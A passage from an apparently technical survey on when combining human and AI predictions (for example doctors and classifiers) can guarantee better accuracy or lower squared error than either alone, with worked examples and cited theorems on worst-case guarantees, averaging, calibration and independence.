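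Treating everyone who coughs is worth ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. Treating everyone without a fever is worth ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5. The best-source strategy is therefore to treat everyone who coughs and ignore the fever. The following 20 patients fit both studies and show why this need not be wasteful, even though fever carries information.

| Symptoms | Covid | Flu | Total payoff if treated |
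|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, no fever | 5 | 1 | 130 |
| Cough and fever | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Fever, no cough | 1 | 5 | −70 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even someone who knew this whole table could do no better than to treat the top two groups, which are exactly the patients who cough. The payoff is 170 for 20 patients, or 8.5 each. Since no guideline can yield more than 8.5 per patient here, none can guarantee more than that in general. Treating only the patients who cough always yields exactly 8.5.

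The general proof shows that such a population exists for any set of sources. A strategy's payoff depends only on the share h of Covid patients and the share f of flu patients whom it treats. In the example, the payoff is 15h − 10f. Treating those who cough gives h = 0.9 and f = 0.5, and treating those without a fever gives h = 0.5 and f = 0.1. One can also treat everyone, treat no one, or reverse either symptom rule. Under the least favourable correlation, any strategy that uses both symptoms has the same h and f as one of these strategies or a random mixture of them. Because the payoff is linear in h and f, a mixture can't do better than the best strategy in it, and each of those strategies uses at most one symptom.

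The same argument applies to a human and an AI if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose a hospital knows how its radiologists and its classifier each perform on positives and negatives, and the radiologists are right 85% of the time and the classifier 80%. Then the most anyone can promise for a combination is 85%. Knowing each agent's quality raises the guarantee from the worse agent's accuracy to the better agent's, but it isn't enough to guarantee complementarity on a single yes-or-no question.

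"Quality" here includes how common positives are, because that can change which source is best. If fewer than 40% of the patients had Covid, treating those without a fever would be worth more than treating those with a cough. Similarly, a classifier that rarely raises false alarms could be the better source in a screening programme but the worse one in an emergency department.

The result also holds under some uncertainty about the agents' quality. De Oliveira and colleagues show that if the decision-maker knows only a range of possible qualities for each source, it is robustly optimal to follow the source whose worst case is best. For example, an AI with accuracy between 80% and 82% would be preferable to a human with accuracy between 75% and 90%.

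### When other strategies do as well

The best-source strategy is the only robustly optimal one if one source is strictly better than all the others and every signal sometimes occurs both when the fact is true and when it is false (full support). Any strategy in which another source ever changes the decision then has a lower guarantee.

The treatment example meets both conditions. If the agency assumed that the two symptoms were independent within each disease, it would expect 5% of Covid patients and 5% of flu patients to have neither symptom. Treating these patients as well as those who cough would then appear to raise the payoff from 8.5 to 8.75. The payoff of this strategy is 8.5 + 15x − 10y, where x is the share of Covid patients with neither symptom and y is the share of flu patients with neither. Each share can be anything from 0 to 0.1. If x is 0 and y is 0.1, the payoff falls to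 7.5.

A calibrated AI that sometimes gives a probability of exactly 1 violates full support, because it never makes that prediction for a negative case. Always following a more accurate human is still robustly optimal, but so is following the human except when the AI is certain. In the worst case, the human is already right about every case on which the AI is certain, so the override changes nothing. Such a population is always possible, because an AI that was certain of more positives than the human detects would be the better source. The override can help in other populations, but it doesn't raise the guarantee.

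If the human and the AI are equally good, following either one or choosing between them at random gives the same guarantee.

### Several decisions or several options

Combining sources can raise the guarantee when there is more than one decision to make. De Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment, worth 30 to a flu patient and −20 to a Covid patient. A patient may receive either treatment, both or neither, and the payoffs add up. Using the cough for both decisions guarantees 8.5 + 6.5 = 15, and so does using the fever for both. Using the cough for the Covid treatment and the fever for the flu treatment guarantees 8.5 + 8.5 = 17. Each decision depends on only one symptom, so the correlation between the symptoms doesn't affect this total.

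The symptom that is most valuable on its own can be useless in this situation. Suppose 72% of Covid patients and 28% of flu patients have a headache. Headache is then worth 8 for each treatment, and its total of 16 is more than cough or fever is worth alone. But cough is better for one treatment and fever for the other, so the robustly optimal guideline ignores headaches.

A chest X-ray report covers several abnormalities, so it resembles the case with two treatments. If separate records show that the AI is better at detecting one abnormality and the radiologist at another, the hospital can assign each abnormality to whoever is better at it. The report is then guaranteed to contain more correct answers, on average, than either would produce alone. This is complementarity, although no single finding is more accurate than the better agent's own.

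A third option can have the same effect. Suppose the agency must choose one of three treatments: a conservative one worth 0 to everyone, an intermediate one worth 30 to Covid patients and −20 to flu patients, and an aggressive one worth 50 and −50. De Oliveira and colleagues split this choice into two steps, from conservative to intermediate and from intermediate to aggressive. Cough is the better guide to the first step and fever to the second. Using each symptom for its better step guarantees 12, compared with 10 for either symptom alone. With two diseases, a robustly optimal strategy never needs more sources than the number of options minus one, so a yes-or-no decision needs only one.

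Combining can also help with a yes-or-no decision if there are more than two underlying possibilities. In another of their examples, an action is worth 1 in the first and third of three states and −0.9 in the second. One source reveals only whether the third state holds, and the other only whether the first does. With either source alone, the best policy is to always act, which yields an average total of 1.1 over three cases if the states are equally common. Together, the sources identify the state exactly, which raises that total to 2. Records that show how each agent performs on each disease, not just on "ill" and "healthy", can therefore support a stronger promise.

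### When only the predictions are visible

The health agency observes the symptoms themselves, but someone who combines a doctor's judgment with an AI's usually sees only their probabilities or recommendations. De Oliveira and colleagues show that this doesn't lower the guarantee if the sources report their full probabilities, because a probability retains everything that one source's evidence reveals about the fact. Yes-or-no recommendations are also enough when there are only two states, but may not be when there are three. In the last example, both sources would recommend acting every time, so their recommendations would reveal nothing and the guarantee would fall from 2 to 1.1.

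Seeing the evidence can still improve accuracy a great deal in a particular population. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, the human sees one and the AI sees the other, and the outcome is positive if the coins match. Each can only predict a probability of 0.5, so no rule that uses only their predictions can be right more than half the time, whereas someone who saw both coins would always be right.

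Research on robust forecast aggregation measures such losses as a rule's regret relative to an ideal aggregator who sees all the experts' evidence and knows how it is related. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, consider two experts and score forecasts by squared error. If the correlation is unrestricted, every rule has a maximum regret of at least 0.25, which is no better than always predicting 0.5. Knowing how often each expert gives each forecast doesn't help, because in the coin example both experts always give 0.5.

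The result is very different if one expert knows everything the other knows, as in populations A and B. When the aggregator can't tell which expert that is, the smallest achievable maximum regret is about 0.0225. According to Chen and colleagues, this regret falls to zero if the aggregator knows how often each expert gives each forecast, because it can then identify and follow the better-informed expert.

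Another approach is to ask the experts for more than a forecast. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking one expert to predict another's forecast can be enough. Suppose the task is to predict the sum of three independent numbers, each zero on average. The human knows the first and third, and the AI knows the second and third. If the numbers are 2, −1 and 3, the human forecasts 5 and the AI forecasts 2. Adding these forecasts would count the shared 3 twice. If asked to predict the AI's forecast, the human says 3, because the human expects the AI's private number to be zero. Subtracting this prediction gives 5 + 2 − 3 = 4, the correct sum.

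The method works only if the human knows which information the AI shares. Few doctors would know this about an image classifier, so the example is probably more useful for human forecasters who know one another's sources.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

A guarantee that holds for every correlation can mean giving up likely gains. In the treatment example, also treating patients with neither symptom can lower the payoff by 1 or raise it by 1.5. If every possible value of x and y is equally plausible, treating them gives an expected payoff of 8.75, so an agency that cared about the average would do it. The theorem shows only that the two separate studies don't justify a promise based on fever, not that fever is worthless.

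A guideline can be optimal under the worst-case criterion and still leave room for improvements that carry no risk. In the version with two treatments, the guideline that guarantees 17 gives no treatment to patients with neither symptom, although giving them both treatments would be worth 10 whichever disease they had. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that the guideline is still robustly optimal, because in the worst case no such patients exist. A sensible agency would add an instruction to give these patients both treatments, which would leave the guarantee unchanged.

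De Oliveira and colleagues show that a common origin for two agents' judgments does not rule out any correlation between them. A radiologist and a classifier looking at the same image, for example, may respond to different details in it, so their errors need not be similar.

The main argument for worst-case reasoning is that people rarely measure these correlations, and measuring them becomes harder as the number of sources and signals grows. If a human and an AI can each give ten possible probabilities, there are 100 possible pairs, and many of these will be rare. De Oliveira and colleagues recommend worst-case reasoning when correlations are hard to establish and the worst case matters most, as with public guidelines for a whole population.

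This defence is convincing only while the data are missing, and little data may be needed. In the treatment example, the agency can decide about patients with neither symptom without knowing the full joint distribution. It needs to know only whether x is more than two thirds of y, which a study recording both symptoms could establish. If a hospital has the human's and the AI's predictions for the same patients, along with the outcomes, it has little reason to assume the worst. But if a manufacturer tested the AI on one group of patients and the hospital audited its doctors on another, nobody has observed whether the AI and the doctors make errors on the same patients. For a single yes-or-no question, the hospital can then promise no more than the better agent's accuracy.

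## How the answer changes with the measure of success

The guarantees so far concern accuracy. If we instead score the predicted probabilities by squared error, averaging the human's and the AI's predictions is reliable, as a few lines of algebra show.

### Averaging under squared error

Let h be the human's probability, a the AI's, and y the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The two errors are u = h − y and v = a − y, and the error of the average is (u + v)/2. Since 2uv = u² + v² − (u − v)², squaring the average's error gives

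((u + v)/2)² = (u² + v²)/2 − (u − v)²/4.

The outcome cancels out of u − v, which leaves h − a. On every case, the average's squared error is therefore the mean of the two agents' squared errors minus a quarter of their squared disagreement. Taking the mean over a population gives

loss of the average = (human's loss + AI's loss)/2 − D/4,

where D is the mean squared disagreement. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

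D can't be negative, so averaging never gives a higher loss than the midpoint of the two agents' losses, which is never higher than the worse agent's loss. Unlike the guarantees for accuracy, this one doesn't require calibration. It holds even if the doctor is overconfident and the classifier is badly tuned, and however their errors are correlated. Choosing an agent by coin toss gives an expected loss equal to the midpoint, so averaging improves on it by D/4.

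Averaging beats the better agent only if the two agents disagree enough. If their losses differ by G, the midpoint of their losses is G/2 above the better agent's loss. Averaging therefore wins exactly when D/4 is larger than G/2, or when D exceeds 2G. With losses of 0.10 and 0.12, for example, D must exceed 0.04, a typical disagreement of more than 0.2.

A slightly worse partner who often disagrees can help more than a slightly better one who nearly always agrees. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found this pattern among five language models forecasting 113 yes-or-no events, using a logarithmic score. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but removing it from the best mix of five forecasts worsened the score by about 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1. They chose and scored the mix on the same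 questions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

### Better probabilities, fewer right answers

In the 34-case example, each agent is right on 29 cases, while the average of their predictions is right on 28. But the average has a lower squared error, 0.081 compared with 0.106 for each agent. The table groups the cases by their pair of predictions, regardless of which agent made which.

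| Cases | Outcome | Predictions | Average | Agents' mean squared error | Average's squared error | Each agent right | Average right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | negative | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 | positive | 0.8, 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | positive | 1, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 2 | 4 |

On the six negatives, averaging replaces a bad prediction of 0.8 and a fairly good one of 0.4 with 0.6. The move from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces squared error by more than the move from 0.4 to 0.6 increases it. Squared error rises ever faster with the size of the error, so the average of two different predictions always has a lower squared error than the two predictions have on average. Accuracy depends only on which side of one half a prediction falls, so averaging can lower it. Here 0.8 and 0.6 both round to yes, so the first move corrects nothing, while the move from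 0.4 to 0.6 turns a correct no into an incorrect yes.

The average is also no longer calibrated, because it assigns 0.6 to six cases and none of them is positive. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that averaging can destroy calibration even when every component is perfectly calibrated. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.65 would make the average classify all 34 cases in this population correctly, but a single pair of predictions doesn't show that the cut-off should move.

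Wood and colleagues proved that accuracy has no equivalent of the identity. Under any combination rule, the difference between the agents' average error rate and the combination's error rate depends on the outcomes, so no measure of disagreement computed from the predictions alone can determine it.

### When the better agent already knows everything

Suppose the AI has all the information the human has, and more, as in population A of the previous section, where the human gives 0.4 to all 15 cases and the AI gives 0.8 to five and 0.2 to ten. Within any group of cases that the human can't tell apart, the AI's probabilities average to the human's. The human's loss therefore equals the AI's loss plus D, so the gap G equals D, and D can't exceed 2G. Averaging their probabilities gives a loss D/4 higher than the AI's.

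In population A, the human's loss is 0.24, the AI's is 0.16 and D is 0.08, so the average's loss is 0.18, which is higher than the AI's. Averaging doesn't change accuracy, though. The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, which round to the AI's answers, so the average and the AI both score 12 out of 15.

Unequal weights don't help here. Ferrario derives the best weights for averaging two predictions under squared error. If both agents are calibrated, the human's best weight is the mean of h² − ha divided by D, where h is the human's prediction, a is the AI's, and D is the mean of (h − a)². When the AI knows everything the human knows, the mean of ha equals the mean of h², so this weight is zero.

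No fixed rule can guarantee a squared error as low as the better agent's either, for the same reason as with accuracy. When the human gives 0.4 and the AI gives 0.8, the same rule would have to return 0.8 to match the AI in population A and 0.4 to match the human in population B.

### Learning from predictions without outcomes

A fixed rule's output depends only on the pair of predictions it is given. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) let the rule also depend on how often each pair occurs, but not on outcomes. In their example, two calibrated forecasters predict rain over a period divided into equal thirds.

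| Days | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. Forecaster 2 gives a 2/3 chance of rain only in the first third, so it rains on two thirds of those days. Forecaster 1 gives a 1/3 chance throughout the first two thirds, so it rains on one third of those days. The rain in the first third already makes up that total, so the middle third must be dry. Predicting rain only in the first and last thirds is right on 78% of days, compared with 67% for either forecaster alone.

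Guo and colleagues proved that if both agents are perfectly calibrated, someone who knows how often each pair occurs can guarantee at least the better agent's score. This holds for accuracy and any other bounded payoff, and sometimes the guaranteed score is higher, as in the rain example. The guarantee weakens gradually if calibration is imperfect. If the forecasts are off by up to two percentage points, the guaranteed accuracy falls by at most four points.

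The same reasoning solves the 34-case example. The human gives 15 cases a probability of 0.8, so 12 of them must be positive. The AI gives 12 of those 15 a probability of 1, so the other three must be negative. Repeating this for the other groups gives the right answer on all 34 cases. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' theorem, because the method gives different answers to the same pair in different populations. A hospital can therefore benefit from running the software on the same patients its doctors assess, even before any diagnosis is confirmed. But the method relies heavily on the doctors being well calibrated.

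The pattern of predictions often does not determine the answer. *Refinement as a Service* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with four equally common groups.

| Group | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Possible share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |

Tang and Zhang point out that neither predictor can be refined here, meaning nobody can split its groups into smaller ones with known shares of positives. Predictor 1 is right on 70% of cases. No rule can guarantee more, because the true shares could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then Predictor 1's answers are already the best possible in every group.

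Under squared error, the same four groups allow a guaranteed improvement. A weighted average with 80% on predictor 1 and 20% on predictor 2 has a loss of 0.208, whichever of the possible shares are the true ones, compared with 0.21 for predictor 1 alone and 0.24 for predictor 2 alone. The gain is tiny, and equal weights would give a loss of 0.2125, which is worse than predictor 1 alone. Under the other measure, nobody can guarantee complementarity without outcomes.

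### The case-by-case benchmark

Ferrario compares combinations with the better of the human's and the AI's predictions in each case, and proves two impossibility results. One is that a rule that always returns either the human's prediction or the AI's cannot beat this benchmark, whatever the task and however the loss is defined.

This is nearly true by definition, because the benchmark takes the smaller of the two losses on every case, and a rule that picks one of them can at best match it. Ferrario concludes that choosing between the agents never achieves complementarity, however often the choice is right. In one of his examples, each agent has an average loss of 2, and a system that always picks the better prediction has a loss of 0. That is a gain of 2 under the usual definition but no gain under Ferrario's. Any hospital would want that system, so failing Ferrario's test is a poor reason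 to reject a way of dividing up cases.

The other result is that in yes-or-no classification, a rule can't beat the benchmark if its output always lies between the human's and the AI's probabilities, as an average does. The outcome is 0 or 1, at one end of the scale, so one of those two probabilities is always at least as close to it as anything between them. The result holds for squared error, cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) and any other loss that never falls as the prediction moves away from the outcome. It doesn't apply to predicting quantities, because the true value can lie between the two estimates. If the human estimates 2, the AI estimates 4 and the true value is 3, the average is exactly right.

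Neither result rules out complementarity as usually defined, where the combination beats the better agent. Ferrario proves that a combination's gain over the case-by-case best can't exceed its gain over the better agent, so a combination can do worse than the case-by-case best and still beat the better agent. In the 34-case example, the average has a squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.028 for the case-by-case best and 0.106 for each agent.

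A rule can avoid the second result by returning a probability outside the range of the two predictions. Ferrario suggests amplified log-odds pooling, which converts each probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), takes a weighted average, multiplies it by a factor greater than 1 and converts the result back to a probability. With equal weights and a factor of 2, this multiplies the two odds. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.8 have odds of 7/3 and 4, and their product, 28/3, corresponds to a probability of 0.90. If the patient is ill, the squared error is 0.01, better than the 0.04 of the closer prediction. If the patient is healthy, the squared error is 0.82, worse than that of either prediction.

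A combined probability outside the range of the individual ones makes sense when the agents have different evidence. Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, imagines two doctors who each put the probability that a patient is healthy at 0.9, one from an MRI scan and the other from a blood test. He argues that someone who saw both results would be more confident than 0.9, whereas every kind of mean gives 0.9. But this depends on the base rate. If the tests err independently, the correct probability is about 0.99 when half of such patients are healthy, but 0.81 when 95% are, because each test then lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.9.

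Amplification also lacks the guarantee that averaging provides. If two calibrated agents share the same evidence and both predict 0.7, doubling the log-odds gives 0.84 and raises the expected squared error from each agent's 0.21 to 0.23. In Ferrario's simulations, which used cross-entropy, a few confident mistakes could outweigh many small gains. With equal weights, the amplified result always falls on the same side of one half as the average, so amplification has the same accuracy as averaging and is just as unreliable by that measure.

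### More than two classes

Nalisnick and colleagues study classification with any number of classes, but they restate Peng and colleagues' theorem without extending it beyond two. Averaging and then choosing the most probable class remains unreliable with three classes, because a yes-or-no population is a special case of a three-class one in which the third class never occurs. It is still an open question whether every reliable rule must essentially follow one agent when there are more than two classes.

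Under squared error, averaging is still never worse than the worse agent, because the identity for that loss applies to each class separately. The same guarantee holds under cross-entropy, because the loss of the averaged prediction is never more than the average of the two agents' losses. Wood and colleagues give an exact identity for cross-entropy, but it requires a different kind of average, which takes the square root of the product of the agents' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1.

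Ferrario extends his second impossibility result to many classes only under cross-entropy. An example with a single patient shows why the result can't extend to squared error or accuracy.

| | Disease 1 (true) | Disease 2 | Disease 3 | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| AI | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

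The human would answer disease 2 and the AI disease 3, and both are wrong. The average puts disease 1, the correct answer, first, and its squared error is lower than either agent's. This can't happen with two classes, because when the agents disagree, one of them is right. Cross-entropy ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong diseases, so it doesn't improve.

More classes make complementarity harder in at least one respect, because the two members' errors must be less correlated. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) estimates that the highest error correlation at which a team can still beat both members falls from 0.75 with two classes to 0.25 with ten and 0.19 with sixteen. Image-classification data gave similar values, but the formula behind these estimates is an approximation for equally common classes, not a guarantee.

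### Choosing a measure

Accuracy suits a single yes-or-no decision in which false alarms and misses do equal harm. If the harms differ, the right measure weights each error by its harm and uses the cut-off those harms imply. Squared error suits a probability that many people will use for different decisions, such as a risk estimate given to patients who differ in their willingness to accept surgery. Squared error is proportional to the average harm over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, if at cut-off c a false alarm does harm c and a miss does harm 1 − c.

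This average can hide large differences between cut-offs. In the 34-case example, averaging does much better than either agent for cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.9. It does worse for cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6 or above 0.9, and equally well for those below 0.4. A clinic that operates whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 would therefore do worse by averaging, despite the guarantee for squared error.

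Cross-entropy is appropriate when near-certainty in the wrong answer is especially dangerous. When an outcome occurs, cross-entropy penalizes a forecast that gave it a probability of 0.01 nearly seven times as much as one that gave it 0.5, compared with about four times under squared error. The case-by-case best is most useful for reviewing past errors, because it shows how many someone could have avoided by trusting the other agent. Before adopting a combination, a clinic should compare it with the better agent at the cut-off it will use.

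## Theorems that assume how the errors are related

Nobody can guarantee complementarity on a single yes-or-no question without assuming something about how the human's and the AI's errors are related. The strongest common assumption is conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, knowing the human's prediction does not help predict the AI's. Under this assumption, for example, the AI is as likely to miss an ill patient whom the doctor misses as one whom the doctor diagnoses.

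### Adding up independent evidence

If both agents are calibrated, conditional independence determines the best combination rule. Let π be the base rate, h the human's probability and a the AI's. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a positive by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among positives than among negatives. A calibrated human's odds, h/(1 − h), therefore equal the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio of the human's prediction. Dividing by the base-rate odds recovers that ratio, and the same works for the AI. Under conditional independence the two ratios multiply, so the combined probability p satisfies

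p/(1 − p) = [h/(1 − h)] × [a/(1 − a)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)].

In logarithmic form, the rule adds the log-odds of the two predictions and subtracts the log-odds of the base rate. Without the subtraction, the base rate would count twice, because each prediction already includes it.

Suppose the human gives a case a 0.8 probability of being positive and the AI gives it 0.4. If half of all cases are positive, the combined odds are 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, which is a probability of 0.73. If 80% of cases are positive, we also have to divide by the prior odds of 4, and the probability is only 0.40. The human's 0.8 then equals the base rate and adds no evidence, while the AI's 0.4 is evidence against a positive.

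The combined probability can lie far outside the range of the two predictions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. If one of them flags a patient and the other's answer is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill, so either agent alone should always answer no. If their flags are conditionally independent, a patient flagged by both has an 83% chance. Among a million patients, answering yes only when both flag a patient finds 490 of the 1,000 who are ill, with about 100 false alarms. Averaging the two predictions would find none of the ill, because the average for a patient flagged by both is still 6.5%.

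As long as the assumptions hold, p is the true share of positives for each pair of predictions. Rounding p at one half then gives the best possible answers from the pair, so the rule is at least as accurate as the better agent in every such setting. The rule requires the base rate, but a batch of predictions is enough to find it, because a calibrated agent's predictions average to the base rate. For someone who sees only one pair and doesn't know the base rate, Chen and colleagues give a log-odds rule whose squared error is never more than 0.0226 above that of an ideal aggregator, compared with 0.25 when the correlation is unrestricted.

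When half of all cases are positive, the rule is the same as Ferrario's amplified log-odds pooling with equal weights and a factor of 2, so it gives the same answers as averaging and rounding. No rule is more accurate than averaging in this situation, although averaging is unreliable in general.

Complementarity requires the combination to do better than the better agent, not just as well. Suppose half of all cases are positive and each agent gives a probability of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9 equally often. Each agent is right 75% of the time, and the independence rule is right 82.5% of the time. If each agent gives only 0.25 or 0.75, it is still right 75% of the time, but every disagreement is a tie and the combination stays at 75%. The gain in the first example comes from disagreements in which one agent is more confident than the other.

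Campagner and colleagues assume conditional independence by default. They also assume that the human and the AI are each right on more than half of the positives and more than half of the negatives. Under these assumptions, they prove that any rule that keeps the shared answer when the two agree is right more than 25% of the time. This guarantee is very weak because it holds even if the rule settles every disagreement wrongly.

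### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known theorem about independent judgments is Condorcet's, from 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as applying to a majority vote between two options, with simple assumptions that the voters are competent and independent. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, larger groups are right more often, and very large ones are almost always right. If that probability is 75%, a majority vote among three voters is right 84% of the time, and one among eleven is right 97% of the time.

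Majority voting gives no gain in accuracy when the only voters are one human and one AI. Tossing a coin when they disagree is the same as following one of them at random, so if each is right 75% of the time, the pair is too.

Majority voting is a special case of adding log-odds. If half of all cases are positive and every voter is 75% accurate on positives and negatives alike, each vote multiplies or divides the odds by three, so the side with more votes wins. If the human is 85% accurate and the AI 80%, the human's vote is worth a factor of 5.7 and the AI's a factor of 4. The best rule then follows the human whenever the two disagree, which is the best-source strategy. So when two judges give only yes-or-no answers of this symmetric kind, assuming full independence doesn't let a hospital guarantee any more accuracy than it could without that assumption. To guarantee more, it needs graded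 probabilities, a third judge, or a situation like the rare disease, where one flag isn't enough to justify a yes but two are.

### Separate records

If independence holds, nobody has to test the human and the AI on the same cases. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that uses one set of cases with known outcomes to train the model and another to measure how often people give each answer for each outcome. Bayes' rule then combines the model's probability with the human's answer. Suppose the model gives a case a 0.4 probability of being positive and a doctor says yes, and doctors say yes to 85% of positives and 15% of negatives. The combined odds that the case is positive are 2/3 × 0.85/0.15 = 3.8, a probability of 0.79. A manufacturer's test of the AI on one group of patients and a hospital's audit of its doctors on another would be enough to combine their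 answers this way.

The original paper, *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021), shows that this formula is a special case of logistic regression for common ways of calibrating the model. A hospital that has both agents' predictions and the outcomes for the same patients can therefore estimate the weights from data instead of deriving them from the independence assumption.

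It is hard to believe that a human's errors and an AI's errors are independent. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, calls some dependence between probability forecasts extremely likely. Keeping a doctor and an AI from seeing each other's answers doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose half of the scans are clear and half are blurred, and the doctor and the AI are each right on 95% of the clear scans and 55% of the blurred ones. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 10.25% of all scans, whereas two independent agents with the same overall accuracy of 75% would both be wrong on 6.25%.

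The independence rule can do worse than either agent alone when independence doesn't hold. For example, if we add 22 negatives to the earlier 34 cases so that half of the population is positive, the rule gives the same answers as averaging. It gets 50 cases right, while each agent alone gets 51.

### Different strengths on different types of case

A weaker assumption is that cases fall into types, such as clear and blurred scans, and that each agent has its own error rate on each type. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) build their theory on this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. They also assume that the combination's error rate on each type is a weighted average of the human's and the AI's, with weights that may differ between types. In the table, the two types are equally common.

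| Error rate | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| AI | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% weight on the better agent | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 80% weight on the worse agent | 26% | 26% | 26% |

One can read the weights as the share of cases each agent decides. With 80% weight on the better agent, the human decides 80% of type 1 cases and the AI decides 80% of type 2 cases. Always picking the better agent for each type would reduce the error rate to 10%.

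Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible in any of the following situations:

- The human's error rate is the same on every type, and so is the AI's.
- One agent is at least as good as the other on every type. The combination can't beat that agent on any type, so it can't beat it on average.
- The combination's loss is a convex function of the two agents' losses. Averaging a convex function over the types gives at least its value at the average losses, and that value is never below the better agent's average loss. Constant weights are one example, since they only produce a weighted average of the two overall error rates.

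Donahue and colleagues average losses, not predictions, so the last result does not contradict the finding that averaging two predictions can beat both agents under squared error. When two predictions err in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel, so their average can have a lower loss than either, even on a single type of case. The theory excludes this by assumption, along with the gain from 75% to 82.5% that two independent agents achieved above. Donahue and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that complementarity would otherwise be trivial to achieve, but the counterexamples to fixed rules show that this claim is too strong. The lemmas are best read as results about deferral, where nobody merges the two agents' evidence.

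Within that scope, they also give an exact condition for complementarity. The condition multiplies the human's weight on each type by the AI's loss minus the human's loss on that type. If the AI is the better agent overall, the combination beats it exactly when the average of these products is above zero, so the human's influence has to be concentrated on types where the AI does worse than the human.

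In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while the AI is off by 0.5. The doctor's judgment gets 25% of the weight on type 1 cases and 75% on type 2. If the doctor's errors are 1 and 0.5 on the two types and the AI's are 0.35 and 0.65, the combined error is about 0.53, which is worse than the AI alone. If the doctor's errors are 1.15 and 0.35 and the AI's are 0.2 and 0.8, the same weights give 0.45, which is better than either alone. The average errors of the doctor and the AI are the same in both scenarios, but the gap between their errors on each type is larger in the second.

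It doesn't matter if the same type is harder for both agents. Suppose the doctor's errors are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47. Type 1 is harder for both, and the combined error is still 0.45. The gaps between the agents on each type are the same as before, and the condition depends only on those gaps and the weights.

Combining can make errors more common for some people. Compared with the human alone, the 80% weighting in the table lowers the error rate on type 2 from 30% to 14% but raises it on type 1 from 10% to 14%. Donahue and colleagues prove that a combination with complementarity can never improve on the human for every type, because the AI would then have to be better on every type, which would make complementarity impossible. Perfect selection would leave type 1 at 10%, so nobody has to be worse off. But if the types are groups of patients, at least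 one group gains nothing from the AI.

These results hold whether or not anyone can recognise the types. But getting from 20% to 14% requires someone to tell the types apart and know which agent is better at each.

### Overlapping information

Amin and colleagues model the relation between the human and the AI through the information they share. The truth is now a number rather than a yes or no, and accuracy is measured by squared error. There are many small clues of equal quality, each of which is the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise. The human and the AI each see some of the clues, and each reports the average of the clues it saw. The overlap λ is the fraction of the AI's clues that the human also saw.

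Precision is one divided by the variance of the noise, so it grows in proportion to the number of clues. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τH for the human's and τA for the AI's. The expected squared errors are

human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τH)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τA)

best combination: 1/(τ₀ + τH + τ̃), where τ̃ = (1 − λ)²/(1/τA − λ²/τH).

The quantity τ̃ is the precision that the AI's report adds to the human's. Extracting it requires knowing the overlap. Amin and colleagues assume that the human ignores the overlap and treats the AI's report as independent evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. With T = τ₀ + τH + τA, the error is then

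1/T + 2λτA/T².

The first term is what the error would be if the evidence really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap.

The table gives the errors when τ₀ and τH are both 1 and the human has six clues, including two thirds of the AI's.

| AI's clues | Shared with human | Human alone | AI alone | Human who ignores the overlap | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
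| 6 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.449 | 0.400 |

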